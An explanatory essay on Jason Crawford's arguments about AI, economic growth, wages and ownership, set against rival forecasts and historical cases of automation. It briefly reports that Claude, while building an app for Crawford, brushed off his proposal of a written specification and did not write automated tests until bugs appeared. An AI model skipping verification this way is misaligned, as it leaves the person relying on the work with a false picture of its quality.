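# Jason Crawford on AI, economic growth and the future of work

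## Crawford, his essays on AI, and the economics behind them

Jason Crawford, founder of the nonprofit Roots of Progress Institute, writes about the history and philosophy of technological progress. Since 2024 he has argued that artificial intelligence could open an "intelligence age", a fourth economic age after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. In this age, AI would do most cognitive work and the economy might grow by ten percent or more a year. (The phrase comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.) Crawford guesses that the change will take decades, and expects people to move from doing work to directing and owning it. His argument belongs to progress studies, the study of how technology, science and institutions have raised living standards and how to keep them rising. Some critics think AI will change the economy much less than Crawford hopes. Others think it will change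 the economy much sooner, with worse results for workers or human control.

Crawford spent 18 years in the software industry as an engineer, manager and startup founder, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford* page. He lists Flexport, Amazon and Groupon among his employers, along with Fieldbook, a cross between a spreadsheet and a database that he co-founded and ran. He started writing about progress in 2017, according to Freethink's *Jason Crawford*, and turned the project into a nonprofit in August 2021, a month before The Christian Science Monitor published *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible* (2021). The nonprofit now runs an annual conference and a fellowship for writers. One fellow, Dean Ball, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Crawford reported on his blog, The Roots of Progress.

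### The essays, in order

Crawford published the earliest of his relevant essays, *Big tech transitions are slow*, in The Roots of Progress in October 2024. He points out that farmers still plowed with horses two hundred years after the first practical steam engine, and he expects AI to spread slowly too, though faster than steam did. In *The future of humanity is in management*, published on January 30, 2025, he claims that people will move up into the manager's role while AI does the work below them.

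Three chapters of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford's book on his philosophy of progress, came out in installments between April 22 and August 19, 2025, according to the dates in the newsletter edition of The Roots of Progress. In Chapter 6, "The Flywheel", Crawford argues that growth strengthens the things that produce it. In Chapter 7, "The Problem-Solving Animal", he argues that ideas drive the economy and that natural resources do not limit it. Chapter 8, "The Unlimited Horizon", turns to AI. *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a reprint of the chapter's first part, presents AI as a way to expand people's ability to choose goals and act on them.

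*No silver bullet* (January 23, 2026) draws on the history of fire safety to argue that protection against AI's dangers will come from many partial measures working together. *As we may vibe* (March 4, 2026) recounts six weeks of building software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Crawford concludes that engineers are already turning into managers, and that the same will happen in law, accounting, graphic design and consulting.

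MIT Press has signed a revised edition of the *Manifesto*. In The Roots of Progress' *2025 in review* (2025), Crawford wrote that the manuscript was out for comment and that he expected the book in early 2027. He has added little on AI and jobs since. His *What is happening in the world* (2026), published for paying subscribers in May, writes up a short talk at his institute's annual team meeting that covered AI among other topics. In June he explained why he uses AI for research and fact-checking but not for drafting. He had asked ChatGPT to write a paragraph he had already written himself, and found its version blander and short of specifics. He wrote that if he ever published good AI prose, he would sign as its editor. From June until early September, The Roots of Progress published two of his essays for the 250th anniversary of American independence, some hiring notices and the institute's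 announcements, but nothing from him on AI and work.

The newsletter also has a section called "Intelligence Age", which is easy to mistake for Crawford's own, but its pieces do not necessarily express his views. The section grew out of a call for stories about future uses of AI that Emma McAleavy, a member of the institute's staff, published in The Roots of Progress in June 2025.

### Some economics, with a bakery

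A *production function* is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology used. Capital here means machines, tools and buildings. Take a bakery with four bakers and two ovens that turns out 400 loaves a day. Its production function would tell the owner how many loaves to expect from a fifth baker or a third oven. The textbook version for a whole economy is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

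where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If K and L both double, so does Y: a second identical bakery bakes another 400 loaves. If only K doubles, Y rises by less, because four bakers can tend only so many ovens.

The remaining letter, A, is *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. If the owner rearranges the kitchen and the same four bakers and two ovens now make 500 loaves, TFP has gone up by a quarter. Nobody can observe A directly, so economists calculate how much growth the extra labor and capital can explain and attribute the rest to TFP. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, a reprint from chapter 7, Crawford recounts how Robert Solow first did this in the 1950s. Between 1909 and 1949, American output per worker more than doubled while capital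 per worker rose by only about 30 percent. With α at one third, a conventional value, 30 percent more capital multiplies output per worker by 1.3^(1/3), or about 1.09. Almost all the rest of the increase has to come from A. Crawford concludes that better technology can keep raising living standards, but adding more machines cannot. He acknowledges that TFP is only a rough measure of invention, because it also includes gains from better business organization and better use of capital.

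The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. If the bakery earns $3,000 a day after paying for flour and power, and $2,000 of that goes to the bakers, its labor share is two thirds. In the formula above, with competitive markets, the labor share equals 1−α, so it stays the same however good the ovens get. A fixed labor share was an acceptable assumption for much of the twentieth century, but it is a poor one when machines can replace the bakers.

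A job is a bundle of tasks, so automating one task doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. If a mixer kneads the dough, the baker still shapes loaves, watches the oven and serves customers. Whether the bakery then needs fewer bakers depends on how much of their time kneading took and how many more loaves people buy once bread gets cheaper. Crawford describes the same pattern in software. He writes that by late 2025 some developers had stopped writing code altogether, and their job had become planning, assigning work to AI agents, testing and reviewing.

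An office can shrink substantially without any occupation dying out. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a group of about 35 that he once ran. He offers this as an insider's judgment, with almost no data, and separates it from the question of whether such an office *should* replace its staff. But if he is even roughly right, the other 25 or so could lose their jobs even if "AI automates tasks, not jobs."

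### Growth that feeds on itself

Crawford's general theory starts from total world output over thousands of years. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially, but the estimates he gathers in The Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* show that the growth rate of world output has itself risen over the long run. A simple model of this is g = cY^b, where g is the growth rate, Y is output, and c and b are positive constants. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, whereas setting b to zero would make it exponential. With b positive, the formula sends output to infinity at a finite date, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it very far.

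Crawford concedes that the figures for early history are reconstructions from thin evidence, so he relies on a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. If income per person was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had grown at 2 percent a year for the previous thousand years, it would have started at a hundredth of a cent. Nobody could live on that, so growth must once have been much slower. The calculation is sound, but it proves less than the theory needs, because it is also consistent with a single jump in the growth rate around 1800 and steady growth before and after.

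Crawford adds a mechanism, a feedback loop in which growth leads to more growth. A richer economy has more surplus to spend on research, which yields better technology and makes the economy richer still. Better science produces better instruments, which advance science further. Railroads and ships widen markets, and wider markets justify more investment in transport. Institutions are also part of the loop. Crawford dates the corporation to the seventeenth century, the research university to the nineteenth and venture capital to the twentieth. In his account, each arose to meet needs that earlier growth had created, and then sped growth up.

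His best illustration is the threshing machine, which breaks wheat open to get at the grain. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, yet around 1800 one workman named Stevenson had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England, and farmers adopted them widely only in the mid-1800s. Even with the idea, a medieval inventor would have lacked precision metal parts, investors, newspapers to advertise in and roads fit to carry a delicate machine. By the 1800s, the shops that built steam engines could also make threshers, and railroads could deliver them. The case makes it plausible that earlier growth helps make later inventions possible, but it does not show how strong the effect is, and the acceleration depends on that.

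Chapter 7 gives the other half of the theory. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outrun food, because land is limited. Romer's reply, which Crawford adopts, is that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning any number of people can use one at once without using it up. If R is a stock of land or ore and N is the number of people, each person's portion is R/N, which shrinks as N grows. If A is the stock of ideas, everyone can use all of A. More people also think up more ideas, so A grows with N. In the production function, doubling labor and capital doubles output, but doubling A as well quadruples it.

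Chad Jones, another growth economist, pointed out that growth in living standards had held roughly steady for more than a hundred years while the number of researchers soared. Under the theory described so far, growth should have accelerated. Some think it has even slowed, a view Crawford takes up in the second part of chapter 6 of The Roots of Progress, quoting Tyler Cowen's book *The Great Stagnation*.

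His answer, taken from Jones, is that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors found that keeping it going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7 percent a year. So exponential growth in the economy needs exponential growth in research, and faster-than-exponential growth needs research to grow faster still. For most of history, a rising population helped to supply that growth in research. But the United Nations projects that population will level off by the end of this century, and in Jones's model economic growth then fades toward zero.

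Crawford considers moving more people into research, which must stop at 100 percent of the population, and raising birth rates, which he thinks could sustain growth but not speed it up. He does not expect better tools to be enough either, since tools have been improving all along and one researcher can use only so many. He thinks growth can get past these limits only if AI can produce ideas without human researchers. Such systems would need no schooling, would know the whole scientific literature and could multiply as fast as people can build chips and power plants. He presents this only as a possibility.

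This is in tension with his hopes for work. In his theory, growth accelerates once humans stop being the bottleneck in research, but he also expects humans to direct AI, which takes time. In *As we may vibe*, three or four agents kept him fully occupied, and his projects moved only as fast as he could review work and make decisions. He also credits his results to almost twenty years in the industry. Unless managers learn to delegate far more to AI and check far less of its work, their attention will limit the acceleration.

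### Where Crawford and his critics part

Crawford thinks double-digit economic growth is plausible but expects the transition to take decades. The most aggressive growth forecasts come from models in which capital can fully replace workers, so output equals technology times capital (the "AK model"). Skeptics point to weak links, which are tasks that stay slow or costly and so limit total output however cheap everything else becomes.

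Crawford allows that people may one day not need to work, and he does not promise that new jobs will always replace the old ones. This leaves open who would own the machines and how everyone else would get an income. In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), a veteran of Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, objects to the usual answers from Silicon Valley and Washington, a universal basic income or an "AI dividend" paid to everyone. He wants full employment to be the goal, and says proponents pitched basic income as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness.

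In the summary of chapter 8 on Freethink, the promise of greater human agency depends on whether "we get AI right". Some critics doubt that avoiding accidents and misuse would be enough to keep people in charge. They worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, one step at a time. Each step looks reasonable to whoever takes it.

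## Will AI speed up economic growth, and how soon?

Crawford's case for faster growth begins with the three economic ages so far. Crawford says world output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. Output takes about 7,000 years to double at a hundredth of a percent a year, but about 23 years at 3 percent. If a fourth age brought a similar jump, to 10 percent or more, the world economy would double about every seven years.

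Three ages give only two jumps to extrapolate from, so no one knows how large the next one would be. In a footnote, Crawford mentions a curve-fitting exercise by the economist Robin Hanson in which each mode of growth was about a hundred times faster than the last. Another hundredfold jump, starting from 3 percent, would mean growth of 300 percent a year. Extrapolating from the same history can therefore give 10 percent or 300 percent, and that history doesn't guarantee a fourth age. Whether one comes depends on whether AI is as basic to production as farming or engines were.

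Crawford thinks AI could speed up economic growth because it might do for cognitive work what engines did for physical work. He doesn't assume superhuman intelligence. An AI workforce consists of copies of one trained model, so a company can test a change against a benchmark, keep what works, and expect every copy to have the improvement. The company can also use a thousand copies for an afternoon and then stop paying for them. Cheap cognitive labor would make legal advice or tutoring affordable for almost everyone, but he expects research to have the larger effect on growth. A lot of invention involves searching through many possibilities. Selman Waksman's process for finding streptomycin and other antibiotics involved screening more than ten thousand strains of microbes, and Carl Bosch's company tried tens of thousands of materials as catalysts for making fertilizer. AI would help with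 work like this even if it only sped up literature reviews, simulations and tests.

His last step is to take labor out of the economy's production function. In the textbook version,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

ten times as much capital raises output only about 2.2 times when α is one third and the number of workers is fixed. If AI and robots could do all the work, the function would shrink to the AK model:

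Y = A × K

Now ten times the capital gives ten times the output. If the economy saves a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sA − δ. With illustrative numbers (not Crawford's) of 25 percent for saving, 5 percent for depreciation and 0.33 for A, growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3 percent a year. If A doubles to 0.66, growth rises to about 11 percent and stays there. In the version with labor, doubling A once would cause a burst of growth that later fades.

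The AK model is an extreme case, but the textbook production function also covers the cases short of it. With a constant workforce and A rising by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1 percent divided by (1−α), where α is capital's weight in production. That is 1.5 percent when α is one third and 10 percent when α is 0.9. In this formula, growth can reach double digits while labor still contributes to production, but only if capital's weight is about nine tenths.

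### A hundred assistants for every American

Crawford also tries to put a date on the intelligence age. A laborer exerts about 100 watts, and Americans use about 10 kilowatts of energy each, so every American already has the energy equivalent of a hundred servants. He estimates that the United States will have a hundred AI assistants per person in roughly 2037. His inputs are one petaflop/s (a million billion calculations a second) for a human brain, 3.9 million petaflop/s for all the Nvidia chips installed worldwide in late 2024, a US share of about 40 percent, and a doubling every ten months. With a population of about 340 million, the sum goes like this:

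- Computing power in the US in late 2024: 3.9 million × 0.4 = 1.56 million petaflop/s
- Needed for 100 assistants each: 340 million × 100 = 34 billion petaflop/s
- Increase required: about 21,800 times, or 14.4 doublings
- Time required: 14.4 × 10 months = 144 months, or 12 years

That gives the end of 2036, so his arithmetic is correct. The date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain needs ten petaflop/s instead of one, the wait grows by less than three years. The doubling time matters far more. If it increased to twenty months, the date would move to the end of 2048.

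In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects 183 gigawatts of American AI data centers by 2032, with investment averaging 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than went into the canal, railroad or electrification booms. Staying on Crawford's path would still require each gigawatt to provide about 1.7 times the computing power of all the Nvidia chips in the world in late 2024. Crawford's estimate therefore depends on much more efficient chips as well as a building boom.

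The weaker assumption is that a petaflop/s amounts to an assistant. A chip with the computing power of a brain is useless without software, and depending on the software, it might run several assistants or only one that is too unreliable to use. Some of the chips will be used to train new models. An assistant also needs data, access to the right systems and someone to give it work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

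### Steam engines, electric motors and software

Crawford agrees that the transition will require more than data centers. In The Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, he begins with the engine Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories didn't widely adopt steam engines until more than fifty years later, and steamships and locomotives came about a hundred years after Newcomen's engine.

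Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, so it could drive a pump but was poorly suited to turning a grindstone. The best way to run a factory with one was to pump water upstream and let it drive a water wheel. James Watt and other inventors later made engines that produced smooth rotation. The early engines also burned so much fuel that they were economical only where energy was cheap, such as at coal mines. Watt's separate condenser made them much more efficient, but they were still too heavy for locomotives until engineers mastered high-pressure steam. Heavy steam machinery damaged the soil, so farms had to wait for the internal combustion engine.

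Electric motors faced a different obstacle. They existed by the late 1800s but transformed factories only about fifty years later. Owners had to do more than replace the big steam engine with a big electric motor. They had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the machines to follow the flow of work instead of lining them up along a drive shaft.

Hardware was most of what held steam back, because every improvement meant building new engines and hauling them to customers. A software company can give all its customers a better model overnight, so the long wait between the first mine pump and the first locomotive is a poor guide to AI. Steam's need for fuel is a closer parallel, since AI needs chips and electricity, and someone has to build the supply. The closest parallel is the need to redesign the factory. A hospital that adopts AI has to decide who checks its output and who is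 liable for mistakes, and a software update can't settle that. An International Monetary Fund article (IMF, 2025) draws the same lesson from steam, electricity and computing.

Even there the analogy is imperfect, because AI can write some of the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. The timing also depends on which AI system is treated as the counterpart of Newcomen's engine. If it is a neural network of the late 1950s, AI has already been through its slow decades, but if it is ChatGPT, released in 2022, they may still be ahead.

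Crawford's statements on timing have shifted a little. In October 2024 he guessed that the transition would take decades and agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that gains over the next few years would be modest. In July 2025 he wrote that AI would "probably" need decades to transform most sectors, because "for now" people still had to adapt it to each new use. In March 2026, he wrote in The Roots of Progress' *As we may vibe* that teams of agents working like a complete software shop were "only a year or so away". He gave no date for the other professions he expects to follow. These statements are compatible, since one industry can change in a year while most of the economy takes decades. But his "for now" means he could shorten the forecast if AI takes over the adapting.

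Several of the limits he named in 2024 are also gone. At the time, developers were still adapting AI to use browsers and outside data, and it had little memory and "scant ability to plan or to fact-check". In his March 2026 account, agents search the web, open files and run code, and some draw up plans for others to carry out. They can also test their work, although he had to teach his own agents to do it properly. He called memory the biggest remaining limitation, since agents started each session with only what was in their notes. The other limits on his 2024 list came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include the slowness of the physical world and social constraints, which better software can work around but not remove.

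### Weak links

Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti build their forecast around limits of this kind. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so any slow one is a weak link. Two equally weighted tasks are enough to see the effect. Suppose a bakery's output is the harmonic mean of its kneading, X₁, and its serving, X₂:

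Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If X₁ and X₂ both equal 1, output is 1. If a machine then kneads unlimited dough for free, the term 1/X₁ drops to zero, and output rises to 2 and stops there. (If the bakers who used to knead move to the counter and double the serving, output rises to 4 and stops again.) With many equal tasks, automating a share s of them multiplies output by 1/(1−s) if the rest don't change. Automating half the tasks doubles output, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated.

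Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no TFP growth through 2023. In their account, a firm automates a task when machines and workers cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate for at least 75 years and to reach at least 5 percent a year in every scenario they tried. But they project that output will be only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, about two years of ordinary growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

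This puts them closer to Crawford than "4 percent by 2040" suggests. In one of their three scenarios, capital ends up earning all income, as in the AK model, and income goes to infinity at a finite date. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually becomes very slow again. Yet they project much the same output per person in all three scenarios for the next 75 years, whether or not machines eventually take over the last few tasks.

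Jones and Tonetti call their numbers "very preliminary", and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critic objects to the model itself. It assumes that new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have every reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It also leaves out AI that improves AI, and "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. Since slow-growing human labor is the main limit on growth in the model, adding digital workers could change the forecast a great deal. The critic admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them, and the essay offers no rival forecast.

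Not all economists hold the slow view. Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for preparing for that possibility.

### Automated research, or slow institutions

The fastest forecasts rely on AI doing AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and the loop can run without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. The loop accelerates only if the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies explosive growth, has a toy model in which better software alone achieves this. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the model yields superintelligence in around a year.

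Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027". In November 2026 all of them predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

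Their main evidence is a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR investigated for 11 weeks, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current increase in speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues use. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

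Much depends on that one estimate. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. 凤凰网 noted that the public version of METR's report omits the evidence that more computing power can't explain the speedup. The forecasters have a respectable record but have tended to predict faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. Even if they are right about 2027, a superhuman AI researcher inside one company would not yet mean double-digit economic growth.

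In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on the gap between the laboratory and the economy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously, but they think human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects the economy. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They also ask whether computer simulation or new rules could shorten the trials.

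They also doubt that the research loop is as close as its forecasters think, because AI does much better on tasks with answers that are easy to check than on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that self-improving AI could eventually break his framework, in which AI spreads like electricity or the internet, but he rules out a laboratory milestone that suddenly puts everyone out of work. Crawford's timeline of "decades" is close to this view. He differs mainly in how far he thinks growth will eventually rise.

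### What the economy looked like in late 2026

So far, AI has affected the American economy mostly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's large economic model with and without the data center boom and found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent counting the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancel out in the growth figures for the third quarter. These estimates don't test Crawford's theory, which is about what AI produces once it is running.

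Productivity is the better test, and AI has had little visible effect on it so far. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly using data up to June. They found that AI was spreading fast but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. This evidence counts against anyone who expected a boom by now, which Crawford, Jones and Tonetti did not. It also does not refute the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, which is about what AI will be able to do.

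METR's figures for Anthropic support those who expect rapid change. 凤凰网 reported that the combined test score of the company's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. But most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and easily checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, and their doubts are about open-ended ones.

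## Will people still have work and income?

Faster growth would not by itself keep people in work, since it could come from machines that do their jobs. Crawford expects people to respond by taking more senior roles. In chapter 8 of the *Manifesto*, he describes workers becoming managers of AI agents, then chief executives, and finally owners who sit on the board. In a February links digest, Crawford (2026) called this "my model for the future of AI".

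### From worker to owner

Crawford argues that AI will help with every task, so people will spend their time assigning work and correcting it. A software engineer will lead a virtual team, and a researcher will run a lab of virtual scientists. He expects them to have plenty to do, because cheaper services would reach many more customers. But if one lawyer with AI can do what ten lawyers did, all ten keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as much legal work. People will also keep these management roles only as long as they manage better than AI does.

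The programmer Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2025) in *Management is the Near Future*, agrees with Crawford that people will manage AI over the next few years, but he isn't sure this will last. A good manager explains how the business works, breaks big projects into pieces and decides how far to trust each team member. These skills also help people get better work from a language model, but Kaufman thinks AI may soon be very good at them too. The last people with useful work might then do physical tasks under an AI's close direction, like a driver following GPS instructions.

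Crawford's digest includes a small example of AI moving into the manager's role. Sam Altman built an app with OpenAI's coding agent, then asked it for ideas for new features. At least a couple of its ideas were better than his, and he felt "a little useless". Crawford reacted more like the programmer Patrick McKenzie, who was more excited than sorry that many of his skills were obsolete, because there would be more important things to learn.

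Crawford argues that if AI learns to manage, people could move up again, to chief executive. He admits that most people today aren't suited to the job, but thinks AI would make it much easier. The head of a company staffed by AI would never have to recruit anyone, settle a quarrel or replace an employee who quits. AI staff would also be cheap, so a business could survive in a market too small to support a human team.

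Running a team is only part of the job, though. One commenter on the management essay in The Roots of Progress, an engineer with three earlier startups, had tried to build a business this way. AI sped up the execution but helped little with finding opportunities, marketing or selling. A sales strategy works less well the more people know about it, and the commenter estimated that everyone selling to American businesses competes for the attention of about two million decision-makers. This was one person's experience, with the weaker AI of 2024. But better software won't give those decision-makers more time, so a boom in new companies would make it harder for each one to sell.

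Crawford says people would move to the board once AI can also do the chief executive's job. They would own the companies, set the goals and judge whether AI had met them, "even if and when humans no longer have to work". In this last step, he accepts an economy that doesn't need human labor, like the one in the AK model. In his account, people will always have a role, but it need not be a job or pay a wage.

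Crawford gives no forecast of unemployment in this part of chapter 8, in *As we may vibe*, or in his June 2026 essay on writing, but others are more specific. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and would bet "pretty strongly" against new jobs fully making up for the losses. The economist Anton Korinek doubts that workers would eventually benefit from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can) as they did from the Industrial Revolution.

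### Crawford tries the manager's job

By March 2026, Crawford had used Claude Code to build a to-do app that works offline, a monitor for his institute's websites and an iPad game that teaches his daughter two-digit addition. He had not programmed for several years, because writing code takes hours of unbroken concentration and he had a nonprofit to run and a small child. He could direct AI agents in shorter periods of free time. Probably no programmer lost a job as a result, since he was unlikely to have hired one to write an addition game.

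Crawford recounts in The Roots of Progress that the agents still needed a boss. When he suggested starting with a written specification, Claude objected that this was too much process and offered to build the app straight from his idea. He agreed, but the app became buggy, and he discovered that Claude had not been writing automated tests. He then had it draft short guides to good engineering practice, which he reviewed and corrected. He also decided what to build and made suggestions about the technical design. He thinks people without his twenty years in technology would struggle to build anything sizable, because they would get stuck on confusing design, bugs and slow performance.

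Yet Crawford also expects AI to take over the job of the experienced technical manager, which he had just done himself. He predicted that within about a year, AI agents would form a complete software shop, with one interviewing the client and others designing, planning, programming and reviewing. The client would only have to bring a vague idea and comment on the drafts. Crawford expects similar virtual firms in law and consulting to do for hundreds of dollars what used to cost tens of thousands. At a hundredth of the price, customers would have to buy a hundred times as much to keep total spending level, and some of that money would go to computing instead of staff.

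Crawford has not moved into management in his main job, writing. He predicted that writers would become editors of virtual journalists, but he still drafts every essay himself. He thinks no AI yet has a real point of view. He also says that signing an essay makes him responsible for its worldview as well as any errors, and that he can't take that responsibility for something he didn't write. Researching and drafting also teach him things he uses in later essays and interviews.

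This last reason complicates his theory. Crawford could supervise Claude because he had spent years doing and managing the work himself. An engineer who never writes code, or a lawyer who never writes a first draft, may not learn enough to correct an AI's mistakes. If companies give the junior work to AI, they will have to train future managers some other way.

In March, the agents also couldn't learn on the job the way a junior employee does. Claude's memory file from its chats with Crawford was about 400 words long, and he thought a human assistant who had talked to him as much would understand him far better. He expected this limit to disappear sooner or later, which would remove one more reason to need a human manager.

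### Draft horses, hand spinners and bootmakers

In *Big tech transitions are slow*, Crawford uses the 1860 US census to show that railroads at first raised the number of draft horses. A train could not collect grain from a farm or deliver goods to a shop, so more rail freight meant more short trips by wagon. The horse was an economic *complement* to the railroad, because cheaper rail transport made horses more useful. Suppose a load once went 100 miles by wagon and now goes 10 miles by wagon and the rest by train. Each load takes a tenth of the horse work, but if freight grows twentyfold, total horse work doubles.

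Trucks and tractors were substitutes for horses. They could do the last ten miles too, and after that extra freight could not keep horses in work. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. A person who directs AI agents is like a horse pulling a wagon to the station. Better AI means more work for that person until AI can also do the directing.

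Unlike horses, people can learn another trade, but that has not always protected them from unemployment. Crawford mentions steam-powered looms in his essay on management, and one reader asked in reply whether he had ever read Dickens. Textile workers did fare badly in at least one trade, hand spinning. In *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution*, Benjamin Schneider estimates that spinning employed up to 8 percent of the population, mostly women and children, around 1770. Using accounts from the time, he found large-scale unemployment that lasted for decades after machines arrived. The mills needed far fewer workers for each pound of yarn, and many were a long way from the spinners' villages.

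The total number of jobs held up better in Victorian bootmaking. In *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Hilary Vipond used individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow the trade as it moved from workshops into factories. Roughly 150,000 handcraft jobs disappeared and nearly as many factory jobs appeared. But the new jobs tended to go to young people entering the trade, while older bootmakers stayed in the shrinking craft.

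The bootmakers show that an occupation can employ as many people as before while the people in it end up worse off. Crawford could still be right to be optimistic about the long run, but the decades in between look worse than the word "promotion" suggests. Both trades are also an imperfect guide to his last step, because a spinning machine couldn't do the other jobs a spinner might look for, whereas AI that can run a company could do most of them.

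### Who would own the machines

Horses also had no claim on what the engines earned, but people can own the machines, and this is Crawford's answer to the loss of wages. In the management essay he suggested that "maybe" people would get their income through ownership, however society settles questions of fairness. One reader replied that Crawford had dismissed the strongest argument against the essay in that sentence. Capital is very unevenly owned, and people who start with little usually build it up by working. If their labor no longer matters much, whoever owns the most when AI takes over might own the most forever.

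Wages could fall a long way even if people kept working. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for a dollar, employers have no reason to pay that person more than a dollar an hour, except where customers want a human. People might still find work at that wage, but they could not live on it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, expect wages to collapse while living standards rise. Both could happen if people get enough income from investments or the government. Their view is close to Crawford's last step, but they are explicit about what happens to wages.

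Few families could live on their investments today. The median American family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, and for many families much of that was home equity. Even if all of it earned 10 percent a year, it would bring in about $19,000. Faster growth might raise the return, but families with no capital would still have no investment income.

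In partial reply, Crawford expects new businesses to need much less capital because AI employees are cheap, and he thinks an automated economy would have plenty of surplus wealth to invest in them. This could help people with good ideas and no money, but only while their ideas still add something, so not once AI is the better chief executive. Another reader pointed out that these businesses would all be renting their AI, so money would flow from every company to a few AI owners. Strong competition among AI companies could keep the rents low, though the reader saw no reason to expect it. A third reader argued similarly that landowners could raise their rents until they took much of the gain, since nobody can make more land. The AK model leaves land out.

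Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else, but *The Intelligence Curse* gives a reason to doubt that they would. Some states rich in oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. If AI produced most of the wealth, powerful people everywhere would have less reason to invest in the public, and today's distribution of power could become permanent. Alaska is one exception to the comparison, since its Permanent Fund pays residents a share of the oil revenue every year. But Alaskans can vote, and the argument is partly about whether voters would still have much influence once the state no longer needed anyone's work.

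A payment would also not give people the board-like role Crawford wants for them, in which they set goals and replace AIs that fail to meet them. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, distinguishes between giving citizens the income from capital and giving them control of the capital itself. A universal basic income provides very little control beyond the vote, so Crawford's version requires shares with voting rights, or something like them.

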